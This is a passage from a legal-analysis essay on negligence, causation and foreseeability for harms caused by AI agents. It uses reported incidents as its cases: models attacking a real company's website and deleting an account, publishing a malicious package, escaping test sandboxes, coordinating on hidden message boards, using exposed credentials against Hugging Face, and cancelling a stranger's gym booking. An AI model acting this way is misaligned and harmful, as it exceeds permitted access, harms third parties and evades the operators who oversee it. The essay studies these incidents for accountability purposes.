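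The Opus 4.7 incident is the best test of actual authority. The fictional company had almost the same name as a real one, and in four separate runs the model found the real company's website and attacked it. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the site was real. Anthropic's researchers later paused one transcript at various points and questioned the model. It said the company was real in 89 per cent of answers and that it was authorised to access the system in 75 per cent. When they asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission.

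The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. With the original transcript, it engaged with the real site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record for a years-old business made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read the site without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's behaviour seems to have depended much more on whether it appeared to have permission than on whether the target was real.

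The model had poor grounds for thinking it had permission, namely that the site was reachable and had the right name. A reasonable person might have started with the same assumption, because exercises like this often include realistic details. But the model then found records of 433 users, which it called real, and later deleted an account. The first probes of the site can count as wrong-target acts. By the time the model deleted the account, the mistake was no longer reasonable, and nothing in the instructions addressed deleting a real person's account.

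The Mythos 5 incident is more troubling because it is doubtful that the model was mistaken at all. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. Registering required an email address, and the model spent hundreds of steps looking for one and at one point tried to get money for a phone number. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

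Anthropic later showed the outputs from this run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also thinks a human participant would have realised from the effort needed to publish the package that this was no longer just an exercise. So a reasonable person would have stopped to ask, whatever the model believed. The wrong-target class should be limited to reasonable mistakes, because otherwise an agent could put almost any harm into it by writing that the victim was simulated.

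The other two models had lost their assigned targets. An internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched elsewhere and broke into a neighbouring system. It eventually recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence that the model was correcting an honest mistake.

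In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise. The faulty command counts against Anthropic, but it didn't give the model permission to attack anyone else.

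### Where the sorting fails

The classes work best when the operator has specified a method or a target. When the goal is vague, the choice between "permitted" and "not addressed" depends on how a reasonable person would interpret it. For human employees, training and the custom of the trade largely determine that interpretation. There is little settled custom for AI agents, so two careful investigators could easily disagree about the same act.

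Implied limits cause a similar problem, because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly explained which systems were in scope. An explicit limit makes the sorting easier, but it doesn't guarantee obedience. When researchers inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time. With three of its own turns in between, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time.

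Cases where the agent has more access than the operator said are even harder to judge. Anthropic's prompts said there was no internet connection, but its test environment provided one. A reasonable person could at first have thought that the connection was either part of a realistic simulation or an error, but an error became more likely as evidence built up. In the Mythos 5 run, the model reached the real internet at about action 30, remarked at action 81 that a website "smells like the REAL internet", and published the package at around action 1,400. An investigator has to decide when it stopped being reasonable to believe the internet was simulated, and the transcript contains no obvious point.

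Operators could also exploit the classes. If harm that the instructions don't address counts against the operator less than harm the instructions permit, operators have a reason to give vague instructions. If forbidden harm counts even less, an operator can add a line to every prompt telling the agent not to break the law or harm anyone. Nearly every harmful act would then be forbidden, though the operator had done almost nothing to prevent it. Employers have tried much the same defence, but courts often hold them liable for acts they had expressly prohibited their employees from committing.

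## Testing what caused the harm

Comparing the agent's route with its instructions shows who chose the harmful act. A claimant in negligence also has to prove that the defendant's carelessness was a factual cause of the harm. Courts usually decide this with the but-for test, under which carelessness is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In Victoria, Australia, the Wrongs Act 1958 puts the test into statute by requiring that the negligence was "a necessary condition" of the harm. English and American courts start from the same test.

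### The but-for test

A court can apply the test in four steps:

1. Describe the harm, for example that a gym member lost first place on a waitlist.
2. Pick out what the defendant did, or failed to do, that was careless.
3. Replace it with what a careful person would have done, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Decide what would have happened then. If the harm would more likely than not have been avoided, the carelessness was a factual cause.

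The most common mistake in testing what caused a harm is to imagine away the whole activity instead of only the careless part. Suppose a driver doing 60 in a 50 zone hits a pedestrian. The accident wouldn't have happened if the driver had stayed at home, but only the speeding was careless, so the court has to ask whether a car doing 50 would also have hit the pedestrian.

The same goes for agents. If Bird was careless because he gave his agent broad permissions and no approval step, we should ask what would have happened if he had used the agent with an approval step. If we asked instead what would have happened if he had booked the class himself, every operator would be a factual cause of everything its agent did, however careful the operator had been.

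The answer can also depend on the precaution. Bird would probably have refused a request to remove a stranger from the list, but might have quickly approved one that showed only a command name and a user number. The effect of a prompt instruction to leave other people alone is even harder to assess, because the agent might have ignored it.

### The gym's three candidates

According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth blamed Bird's request about the waitlist, arguing that Bird asked whether the agent could move him to first place when the software had no legitimate feature for doing so. Whether this request caused the agent to remove the stranger depends on the order of events, which is disputed. If Bird asked before the removal, it probably would not have happened without his request. If he asked afterward, only his original request for a class could have been a cause, and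 it would be hard to call that request careless.

The model's choice was also a but-for cause. In Aikido's re-creation, the same model left other members' reservations alone in eight runs out of ten, so it could have chosen differently. But a claimant against Anthropic would have to identify something the company did carelessly in training or releasing the model. The claimant would then have to show that a more careful developer's model would have left the stranger's reservation alone, and nobody has such a model to test.

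The missing authorisation check is much easier to test as a cause. The server's checks on bookings and waitlists had stopped the same agent, so a check on cancellations would almost certainly have stopped the removal.

The checks that worked were also but-for causes of part of the harm, because the agent could have put the stranger back if the server had checked nothing. Nobody would call those checks careless, so a court has to start with the careless act rather than a list of everything that made a difference.

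The but-for test can't separate instructed harm from initiated harm either. Bird's message would be a but-for cause whether he had typed "cancel the first person's reservation" or had typed only "book me a class" and the agent had cancelled the reservation on its own initiative.

### Where the test fails

The best-known failure of the but-for test occurs when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have done the damage, neither was necessary, and the test would excuse whoever started either fire. American courts therefore make an exception and treat each fire as a factual cause.

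Agents easily produce backup causes, because many copies of one model may work on the same obstacle. METR found that OpenAI's agents had set up another message board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. Removing any one agent might have changed very little. This is a minor problem for OpenAI's own liability, because the court would ask about the company's carelessness and OpenAI ran all of the agents. It would be a serious problem if the agents had belonged to different operators.

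Omissions are difficult because the court has to imagine an act that never took place and trace its effects. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1969), a hospital doctor carelessly sent away a night watchman who had drunk tea containing arsenic. The watchman died, but his widow lost the case because treatment would almost certainly have come too late. Similarly, a claimant who blames a missing safeguard has to prove that it would have worked in time.

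Some careless acts only raise the probability of harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. The patient lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. In a few situations, mainly when several employers exposed a worker to asbestos, English courts relax the rule that a claimant must prove the carelessness probably caused the harm.

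Suppose a careless prompt raises the chance that an agent takes a harmful route from 15 per cent to 20 per cent. If the carelessness never prevents a harm, its share of the harms is

(20 − 15) / 20 = 25 per cent.

On these figures alone, every claimant loses because the harm in any single case would probably have happened anyway, even though the prompt caused a quarter of the harms. That share exceeds 50 per cent only when carelessness more than doubles the risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US appeals court set that threshold for claimants who relied on statistics to show that a drug had caused birth defects.

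### Halpern and Pearl's definition

*Causes and Explanations* (2005), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposes a definition of causation that handles backup causes. The definition keeps the idea that a cause makes a difference, but it lets an investigator look for that difference in circumstances slightly unlike the real ones.

The investigator first builds a model, which lists the relevant events and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. An event is then an actual cause of the harm if it meets these conditions:

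- The event and the harm both happened.
- The investigator can fix some other events, either as they really went or differently, so that the harm now depends on this event.
- With the event back in place the harm still follows, even if the investigator restores other parts of the model to the way they really went. This stops the imagined changes from doing all the work.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

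Suppose two gym members' agents each send a command to cancel the same stranger's reservation. The first command cancels it, and the second arrives a moment later, when there is nothing left to cancel. The first command fails the but-for test, because without it the second would have canceled the reservation.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the second command removed nothing. The reservation would then have survived without the first command, so the first command was a cause. The second command was not a cause, because it makes a difference only if the investigator supposes that the first was never run. Even then, if the fact that the second command removed nothing is held fixed, the reservation survives whether or not the second command runs.

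This matches what most people would say, but the answer depends on the model. If the investigator leaves out which command removed the reservation, the two look identical and both count as causes. Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 so that the investigator can hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. This removes some odd results, but someone still has to decide what to include in the model.

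### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) extends the definition to measure degrees of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that cause decisive. An event that isn't a cause scores 0.

Suppose five agents on a message board vote on whether to attack a server, and three votes are enough.

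| Votes to attack | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree for each agent voting to attack | Sum of the degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 2/3 |

With five votes to attack, two others have to switch before one agent's vote decides the outcome, so k is 2 and that agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

These degrees can't be shares of blame, because shares of one loss have to add up to 1. In the gym case, if Bird asked first, his request, the model's choice and the missing check each have a degree of 1, for a total of 3, since changing any one of them would have saved the stranger's place. An agent's degree also falls when more wrongdoers join in. It drops from 1 to 1/3 when two more agents vote to attack, though the agent's own vote is just as bad as before.

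The degree of responsibility also doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting. Neither measure includes how careless the person was, which courts consider when they divide damages. The degree of responsibility is more useful as a measure of redundancy, because a low figure indicates that fixing one cause would probably not have prevented the harm.

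### Reruns as evidence

A court judging a human defendant has to infer from testimony and common sense what would have happened without the careless act. When an AI agent is involved, an investigator can sometimes test this by rebuilding the environment, changing the careless act, and running the task again. The investigator has to run the task many times both with and without the change, because the same agent may behave differently on each attempt.

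A few reruns are weak evidence. If the gym agent cancels a stranger's reservation in 20 per cent of runs, ten runs in a row will include no cancellations about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). An operator who added a new rule to the prompt and then saw ten clean runs could easily credit the rule when the result was only luck.

Reruns cannot answer some questions. According to OpenAI, the main model in the Hugging Face incident had trained while agents were already using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. An internal team had noticed both in late May. OpenAI would have to train the model again to find out whether stopping the training at that point would have prevented the intrusion. The existing model cannot be tested either because, according to METR, even OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use it.

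### The unsolved tasks

OpenAI's records do allow a comparison between tasks. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but OpenAI found that these tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board.

To turn this into a ratio, call the number of discussed tasks N. The rate of discussion among the unsolved tasks is 0.93N/198, and among the other 700 it is 0.07N/700. Dividing one by the other cancels N:

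(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. OpenAI rounded the 93 per cent, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Even if agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

The association is very strong, and the order of events is right for a causal link, since the tasks were unsolved before the board existed. It also fits METR's view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for help with the task in its first message.

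The figure still doesn't prove that the unsolved tasks caused the intrusion. It counts topics of discussion, and agents naturally ask for help with tasks they can't do. It also doesn't show which agents attacked Hugging Face. Unsolved tasks also take longer. *ExploitGym* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best agent solved 157 tasks within two hours. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning than its products allow, and it found that agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the board. A smaller reasoning budget might have prevented the intrusion even if the benchmark had kept every impossible task.

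An impossible task was not enough to make an agent join. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the main board. If OpenAI spread the tasks roughly evenly, several thousand agents must have had unsolved ones.

"Unsolved" doesn't quite mean "impossible" either. The benchmark's creators consider 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible, well above the 22 per cent that were unsolved. If they are right, at least 70 or so impossible tasks were in the "solved" group, perhaps because a model had once got the right answer by another method.

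A better test would give similar agents equal budgets and the same program in two versions, one where the specified vulnerability works and one where it doesn't. METR found that the agents had built exploitable versions of many of their impossible targets, so making such pairs looks feasible.

### What OpenAI's reruns prove

After the incident, OpenAI tested one of the precautions it had left out, the production system prompt and harness that its customers' agents use. It built an evaluation that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with that prompt and harness.

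By the same arithmetic as before, a hundredfold cut means the precaution would have prevented about 99 per cent of these break-ins, far more than a civil claim requires. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and its blog post doesn't name the model tested. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

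The 99 per cent figure also applies to single runs, whereas hundreds of agents carried out the intrusion. Suppose 20,000 agents each had a 5 per cent chance of breaking out. About 1,000 would break out, and cutting that chance a hundredfold would still leave about ten. Ten might have been enough, because a few agents made the decisive discoveries. Or the attack might have died out, since METR found that agents using the board achieved things that agents working alone probably could not. Only a rerun with many agents and a shared board could show which would have happened.

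OpenAI left the safeguards out on purpose, to measure the most its models could do. The but-for test gives the same result whether a precaution was omitted deliberately or forgotten. But the deliberate omission shows that OpenAI had the precaution available, which helps a claimant argue that leaving it out was careless. OpenAI could reply that the omission was reasonable for a test inside a sandbox. The reruns can't settle whether it was, because that depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether the company should have expected the sandbox to fail.

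The fact that the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests were switched off is a weak basis for a claim. OpenAI says they would have flagged the ExploitGym work itself as unsafe, so switching them on might have prevented the test altogether. The comparison would then be between running the test and not running it, which is like comparing the speeding driver with one who stayed at home instead of one who kept to the limit.

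A claimant would have a stronger case by pointing to a precaution that left the test intact, and the obvious one is monitoring the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

An alert would have prevented the harm only if someone had acted on it, and there is evidence that nobody would have. On 27 June a security tool had flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store to pass messages and to get into other systems. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

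OpenAI could therefore argue that monitoring would have made no difference, but English law limits that defence. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998), a doctor carelessly failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, but said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that the hospital would still be liable if failing to insert the tube would itself have been negligent. The family lost because it would not have been. Under the same rule, if a careful team would have shut down a sealed test after seeing its agents reach the internet, OpenAI could not rely on the argument that its own staff would probably have done nothing.

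## Deciding whether the harm was foreseeable

A claimant who proves that a more careful defendant would have avoided the harm can still lose if the harm was not foreseeable. A defendant whose agent found its own route will argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether that defence works depends on how precisely the court describes the harm and on what the defendant already knew about its agents.

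### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability can come up at three stages of a claim. At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the defendant had to take care towards people like the claimant. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked loose a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The fireworks exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's act would endanger her.

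American state courts still disagree about this use of foreseeability, and Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, sorts them into three groups. Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska courts start from the same presumption but let strong policy reasons defeat it. New York courts examine the facts of each case closely, so a judge can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

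At the breach stage, the court asks how much care the risk called for. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing a test for a week would cost $1 million and would prevent an escape that would do $50 million of damage. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of an escape is above 2 per cent (1/50).

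P is the chance a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, and L covers everything that might have gone wrong. Jonathan Cardi, a law professor whom Abungu cites, gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. In Victoria, where the gym case arose, the Wrongs Act requires the risk to have been foreseeable and "not insignificant".

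At the proximate cause stage, the court asks whether the harm that actually happened was the kind the defendant should have guarded against. Most arguments about an agent's unexpected route belong at this stage. In the United States, a jury usually decides both this question and breach.

### The kind of harm and how it came about

The leading case is *Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961). Engineers on a ship in Sydney Harbour carelessly let furnace oil leak into the water, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the engineers could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The engineers could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council held that this did not make the ship's operator liable for the fire, a different kind of damage.

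Two years later, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) limited that defence. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, and a lamp fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords disagreed, since a child burning himself on an unguarded lamp was foreseeable, and it made no difference that the burns happened in an unusual way.

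*Doughty v Turner* (1964) is hard to reconcile with this. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. A minute or two later, the heat caused a reaction in the cover that nobody had known was possible, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. The injured man argued that a splash was foreseeable and that an eruption was only a variation on it. The Court of Appeal held that the eruption was a different kind of accident and rejected his claim.

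If the court in *Doughty* had described the harm as burns from hot liquid, the worker would probably have won. One way to reconcile the two cases is to look at what made each act dangerous. An unguarded lamp can burn a child however the fire starts. A cover falling into a vat might splash people nearby, but in *Doughty* that danger had passed by the time the worker was burned.

American courts also say that an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim, but they have allowed claims involving some very odd ones. In *Bunting v. Hogsett* (1890), a collision sent an engine round a circular stretch of track until it hit the same train again and injured a passenger. The court held that the injury was foreseeable.

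Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, in its final statement, that a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". That exception depends on whether the agent's acts were foreseeable, whereas the test in *Hughes* was whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. If an agent stole data, which is a foreseeable harm, by a method nobody had thought of, a defendant could try to use the taskforce's wording to escape liability, but under *Hughes* that argument should probably fail.

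### The risk test

Under section 29 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs, a careless person is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its standard example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops the gun on her toe and breaks the toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, not because the gun was heavy, so the hunter isn't liable for the broken toe.

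The harm-within-the-risk test usually gives the same answer as asking what was foreseeable, but it starts from the defendant's mistake instead of the accident. To apply it to an agent, a court would identify the missing precaution, ask what it was meant to prevent, and check whether the harm was of that kind.

English judges have reasoned in much the same way. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords thought the council should have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. The council had already accepted that it should have removed the boat, so guarding against the wider risk would have cost it nothing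 extra.

### Choosing a level of description

The cases leave a lot of freedom in how to describe the harm. Here are three descriptions of the gym harm and three of the Hugging Face harm.

| Level | Gym | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | An agent harms someone while doing its task. | Agents misbehave during a test. |
| Middle | An agent removes another customer's booking or waitlist place to benefit its user. | Agents escape a sandbox and break into another organisation's systems. |
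| Narrow | An agent finds that cancellations lack an ownership check, tries one on the first person in the queue, and can't undo it. | Hundreds of agents coordinate through folder names in a package store, then use a specially made dataset to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. |

Almost anyone could have foreseen the harm if it is described broadly, but probably nobody foresaw its specific details. The claimant's lawyer will therefore describe it broadly and the defendant's lawyer narrowly. The Restatement's commentary accepts that no rule can determine how specific the description should be.

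There are still good reasons to prefer the middle level of description. The only precaution a broad description suggests is not using agents at all. Under a narrow description, liability would shrink as agents became more inventive, because a capable agent's exact sequence of actions will nearly always be new. A middle-level description identifies who might be harmed and how, which people need to know to choose a precaution.

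The risk test also leads to the middle level in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says its sandbox controls were meant to address risks including "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" and the use of prohibited destinations. A company that builds a barrier to keep agents off other people's networks has already identified the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI didn't need to predict that the victim would be Hugging Face or how many servers the agents would reach, since courts generally don't require anyone to foresee the full extent of a harm.

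At the middle level, the gym case has a different answer for each defendant. The booking company should have checked who was cancelling a reservation precisely because someone might otherwise cancel a stranger's, and it makes no difference that an AI agent did this rather than a spiteful member. Bird's case is harder to judge because members normally can't change each other's bookings, so he could reasonably have assumed that his agent couldn't either. But if he had already asked to go to the top of the waitlist, he could have foreseen that other people would lose their positions, because his request required it.

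### Should courts relax the test for AI?

Abungu thinks the existing tests can be unfair to people injured by agents. Developers could build more transparent systems, such as decision trees or simple rule-based programs, but they choose large neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to let a model find its own strategy instead of specifying each step. On this view, opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices, so developers should not be allowed to use either as a defence.

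The proposal would leave breach and proximate cause as they are and change only the duty stage, where courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent. Abungu gives the example of a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might get the claim dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error. Under the proposal, the family would pass the duty stage and a jury would consider breach and proximate cause.

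The argument about choice is weaker than it looks, because no decision tree could carry out an open-ended request by writing code and trying different tools. The developer's choice is whether to build agents of this kind at all, and blaming developers for that choice is closer to strict liability than to negligence. A simpler reply to a developer who says its agent was unpredictable is that a developer who knows it can't predict what an agent will do has a reason to limit what the agent can access.

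The proposal also wouldn't help in either of the main cases here, because it covers only personal injury. It would help most in states where judges dismiss such claims early.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further at the proximate cause stage. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he starts from the point that advanced AI imposes risks on people who have no dealings with the developer. According to Abungu, Weil wants courts to hold developers liable when the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not.

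In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reaches a similar position without asking for much change in the law. Negligence already requires only that the category of harm was foreseeable, and it is foreseeable that an AI system will make errors. Herbosch therefore thinks much of the worry about unpredictability comes from treating AI as more exceptional than it is.

This fits *Hughes* well, but it requires naming the category. Herbosch assumes that current AI is limited to specific tasks with easily identified harms, such as a collision by a self-driving car, and accepts that the answer may change as agents become more autonomous. That assumption no longer holds for many agents. An OpenClaw assistant can book a class, write code or send an email, and a court can infer little from the model's name about what might go wrong.

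The agent's access is a better guide to what the operator could foresee. An operator who connects an agent to a booking system can foresee trouble with bookings, and one who gives it a company email account can foresee damaging emails. The categories of foreseeable harm widen as the operator adds permissions, which seems fair, since the operator chooses them.

The usual objection to general categories, that they make liability unlimited, isn't much of a problem at the duty stage. If it is enough to foresee that an agent might misbehave, every harm an agent causes is foreseeable, but owing a duty doesn't by itself make someone liable. Drivers owe a duty to nearly everyone on the road, but are liable only when they drive carelessly.

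It is a much bigger problem at the proximate cause stage. Suppose a company carelessly lets an agent send emails without review, and the agent instead breaks into a hospital's computers and delays an operation. If the company had no reason to expect hacking, it was careless only about emails, so under the risk test it isn't liable for the delayed operation. But if the court described the risk as "misalignment", the company would be liable, which is like making the hunter pay for the broken toe. Weil's approach avoids this result only if "the general risk" means something like the middle descriptions in the table.

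Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability may establish that somebody owed a duty, but can't show how to divide fault between a user and a developer who could both have foreseen the harm. This is correct, though foreseeability was never meant to divide fault. Courts use other rules for that, and Yao proposes one based on the record of the interaction.

None of these approaches requires a claimant to explain why the model took the route it did. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is harder with a task as open as ExploitGym, where an outsider can't easily tell what a careful test would have looked like. A claimant there would need evidence of what the company knew.

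### What OpenAI had seen before 8 July

A claimant can prove foreseeability most directly by showing that something similar had already happened. OpenAI's agents had behaved in similar ways for two months before they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has published an account of the main events, but the legally important fact is how much of the earlier behavior its staff noticed at the time.

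| Date | What the agents did | What staff noticed at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 May | An agent that needed files from Google Drive tried to reach the internet through the package store, and failed. | Nothing that OpenAI reports. |
| 13 May | An agent with permitted internet access looked for a missing file on Hugging Face and tried a user's exposed access token. | Nothing that OpenAI reports. |
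| 26 May | By this date, agents had reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package store. Others, in unrelated work, used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store and scanned the research network. | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the run continued. |
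| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package store unavailable. | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline. |

OpenAI then removed a shared password from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the package store, and limited the requests agents could make to it. It reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

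The May events look the most damaging, because agents had already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face itself. But a court would need evidence that someone at OpenAI knew or should have known about this. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the later intrusion, though this hardly matters for foreseeability, because an earlier accident can warn of a later one even if it didn't cause it.

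The June and July events are better evidence, because responders saw them as they happened. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents on this same test had attacked and taken control of one of its own systems. As far as its account goes, it had not yet seen agents break into another company. But only the network boundary kept such attacks inside OpenAI, and a team had already seen agents get past it in May. This weakens the argument OpenAI could make that damage inside its own network is a different kind of harm.

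Perhaps no single person knew all of this. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. That would probably not help OpenAI much, because under US agency law a company generally has notice of facts its employees learn if they are material to the employees' duties, including what security responders learn about a break-in. A court could also treat the failure to pass on the May observations as carelessness in itself.

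Researchers had also published a warning in the ExploitGym paper, which came out on 11 May and had OpenAI staff among its authors. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but only 120 counted because the model got the other 90 (43 per cent of the total) through vulnerabilities it was not supposed to use. Voss concludes that OpenAI had itself said this could happen.

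The 90 disallowed successes show that a model will take another way in when it finds one, which made it foreseeable that agents would depart from the assigned method. They don't show models leaving the test environment to attack a third party. The paper is therefore useful to a claimant mainly in combination with the June and July break-ins, in which agents did the same thing to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

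Voss also reports that several people have defended OpenAI by arguing that removing a car's brakes for a crash test doesn't make the crash a crime. In a negligence claim, the comparison favours the claimant, because anyone who removes the brakes expects a crash and so has to make sure the car can't leave the test track.

### OpenAI's reply about hindsight

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that led agents away from their goals.

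Courts try to avoid using hindsight to decide whether harm was foreseeable. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. Doctors knew about this danger by the time of the trial, but not in 1947, when the injuries happened. The patients lost, and Lord Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

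Part of OpenAI's reply is fair on this basis. OpenAI found many of the patterns in its training data only by searching old records for behaviour it already knew about, so a claimant can't simply count everything in the technical report as something the company should have known in June.

Nobody needed hindsight to see the alert of 27 June or the break-in that responders found on 5 July. Each part of the "confluence" was also at least partly visible beforehand. The benchmark's creators had estimated that many of its tasks were impossible, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its staff had seen agents exchanging messages. Under *Hughes*, the exact combination doesn't have to be foreseeable, though OpenAI may well be right that nobody could have predicted it.

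OpenAI has a better argument about breach. It had found a flaw, fixed it, and restarted the tests behind tighter controls. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody knew about. A reasonable company might have thought the fix was enough. But the flaw OpenAI had fixed was the third that agents had exploited in the same software in about six weeks. A careful company would probably have expected a fourth and restarted the tests only behind a second barrier, or with someone watching.

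We can't say precisely how likely an escape seemed on 7 July, but the risk didn't have to be large. In *Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the owners of two ships damaged in the same harbour fire brought their own claim. On their evidence, a ship's engineer would have known there was a small chance of the oil catching fire. The Privy Council held that this was enough, because the possible damage was serious and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

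Stopping ExploitGym would have burdened OpenAI somewhat, though probably not much compared with the harm. After the incident, OpenAI blocked outbound traffic and removed the package store from its research environment altogether. US courts don't let claimants use later repairs like these to prove negligence, but they may admit evidence of the repairs to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

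On the public evidence, the intrusion was foreseeable at the middle level by 7 July. Whether restarting the tests was careless is harder to judge, because that depends on how good the new controls looked at the time, and OpenAI has published little about how it decided to restart.

### What private operators can be expected to know

Bird had no security team and no earlier alerts. A court would ask what a reasonable person in his position would have known on 30 April 2026, taking into account any special knowledge he had from working for an AI company.

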